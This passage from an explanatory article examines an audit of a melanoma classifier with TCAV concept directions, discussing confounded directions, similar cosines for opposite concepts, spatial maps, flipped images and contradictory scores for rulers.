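Directions with accuracies of 50% to 65% gave much the same scores as the more accurate ones, which was one warning sign. The diagnoses in the example images could explain this. Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for melanomas and 0 for benign lesions, another measures streaks, and the output depends only on the first. Suppose also that melanomas make up 60% of the images with irregular streaks, 30% of the comparison images and 10% of the images with regular streaks. The difference of means then has a first coordinate of 0.3 for irregular streaks and −0.2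 for regular ones. Their TCAV scores for melanoma are 1 and 0, as a dermatologist would expect, even though the output does not depend on streaks.

The mistake would not show up in the accuracy. A perfect melanoma detector that could not detect streaks would correctly classify 60% of the images with irregular streaks and 70% of the comparison images. Its accuracy would be 65%, within the range the team measured against "absent" images. An analyst could rule out this mistake by using the same share of melanomas in both sets.

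Agreement between layers does little to rule out this kind of error, because the directions in every layer come from the same example images. If those images contain too many melanomas, the bias can appear in all the layers.

### Opposites that resemble each other

The team then compared the directions with a similarity matrix. They expected opposed concepts to have negative cosines, or at least to resemble each other less than they resembled other concepts. Nicolson gives the average cosines for one late layer:

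| Opposed pair | Random comparison images | "Absent" comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular vascular structures | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Typical and atypical pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Regular and irregular dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Regular and irregular streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Regular and irregular pigment network | −0.01 | 0.13 |

With "absent" images, six of the ten concepts were clearly closest to their own opposites. Regular vascular structures, for example, had a cosine of 0.11 with irregular ones and zero or negative cosines with every other concept.

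These cosines are small, but cosines between directions for the same concept are small too. With "absent" images, two directions for one concept had an average cosine of only 0.33 to 0.43, even though they shared all 70 concept images. A cosine of 0.11 is about a third of the cosine between two directions for the same vascular concept.

The team suspects that the directions for opposite concepts became similar because they shared a pool of comparison images. They conclude that these directions do not represent the concepts in their labels. The directions from random images did not show this pattern in the similarity matrix, but they detected the concepts poorly. The team therefore declined to interpret the clinical scores from either set, even though the scores were plausible.

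The refusal is sound, but similar directions for opposite concepts don't by themselves show that something went wrong. Suppose one coordinate measures how many streaks a lesion has and another measures how regular they are. Lesions with regular streaks are at (2, 1), lesions with irregular streaks are at (2, −1), and lesions without streaks are at (0, 0). If both concepts are compared with lesions without streaks, their directions have a cosine of 0.6, because both include the presence of streaks. Now suppose the comparison images are 40% regular, 40% irregular and 20% without streaks. Their mean is (1.6, 0), and the cosine becomes −0.72.

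The measured cosines moved the same way when the comparison images changed, though by much less. So the "absent" directions may have measured something real, such as streaks of any kind, but their TCAV scores would still be weak evidence about irregularity. A relative CAV, which contrasts irregular with regular examples, would avoid this problem.

In the matrix for random images, the directions for atypical pigmentation and for irregular dots, streaks and pigment networks had cosines of 0.06 to 0.14 with one another, higher than any opposed pair. This could be because the directions share a component for melanoma, as in the example above, or because the features occur together in the same lesions.

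### Spatial maps and flipped images

The spatial maps for every clinical concept had their weight concentrated in the centre, where the lesion is. This rules out some errors, such as a "streaks" direction that mainly measures the edge of the image. The maps can't show whether a direction measures regular streaks, irregular streaks or melanoma in general, because all of these appear in the lesion.

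The maps were more informative for the confounders. In the earlier layers tested, the direction for dark corners had large weights in the corners, as it should. The direction for dark borders had large weights only at the top, so it probably missed borders elsewhere. In later layers, the maps became less distinct and accuracy for both concepts fell.

To correct the bias towards the top, the team randomly flipped the example images horizontally, vertically or both, and estimated the directions again. Accuracy improved for all three confounders, and their TCAV scores became significant in more layers. But the map for dark borders remained almost as lopsided as before. The team infers that the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly, so balancing the examples could fix only part of the problem.

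Before the flips, the confounders had often seemed not to matter. Afterwards, the scores gave some evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners, though they varied widely between comparison sets. A non-significant score from a poor direction is therefore not evidence that a network is unaffected by a confounder.

### Contradictory scores for rulers

The scores for rulers still contradicted each other after the flips. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma output in layer 3.4 but lower it in layer 4.2, which is closer to the output. The directions' accuracies in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, too little to justify trusting one layer over the other, and the team drew no conclusion about rulers.

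It is not certain which layers disagreed. Nicolson's plot of the scores stops at layer 4.1, and *Explaining Explainability* elsewhere advises against computing TCAV scores in layer 4.2, because the computation after that layer is linear, so each direction can score only 0 or 1. If the text does mean layer 4.2, a score below neutral shows only that most of the 30 directions had a negative sensitivity, however small.

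### What remains unknown about the classifier

The directions and scores in this audit cannot show whether the network uses irregular streaks or rulers to detect melanoma, and they give only weak evidence that it uses dark corners. Even a reliable sensitivity would not show how much the network relied on a concept, as Nicolson points out. There is also no agreed way to combine the sensitivities of several layers into one answer for the whole network.

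The team tested only one network, and another trained on the same images might behave differently. The directions were noisy because each concept had only 70 images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* suggests that more comparison images might not have made the TCAV scores more stable.

The results also don't show that Yan and colleagues' directions were wrong. Their network and images were different, they did not use TCAV scores, and it is unclear what comparison images they used for the clinical concepts. They successfully corrected for dark corners, which is evidence that the direction for that confounder was useful. This is much weaker evidence that their clinical directions were useful, since those were far less accurate.

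Editing the images would test the confounders more directly. Someone could paste rulers into photographs of benign and malignant lesions, or crop away dark corners, and measure how the melanoma output changes. Cropping or pasting elsewhere in the same photographs would show how much of the change comes from the editing itself. The clinical concepts are harder to test this way, because making regular streaks irregular without changing anything else about a lesion would require a very good image generator and a dermatologist to check the results.
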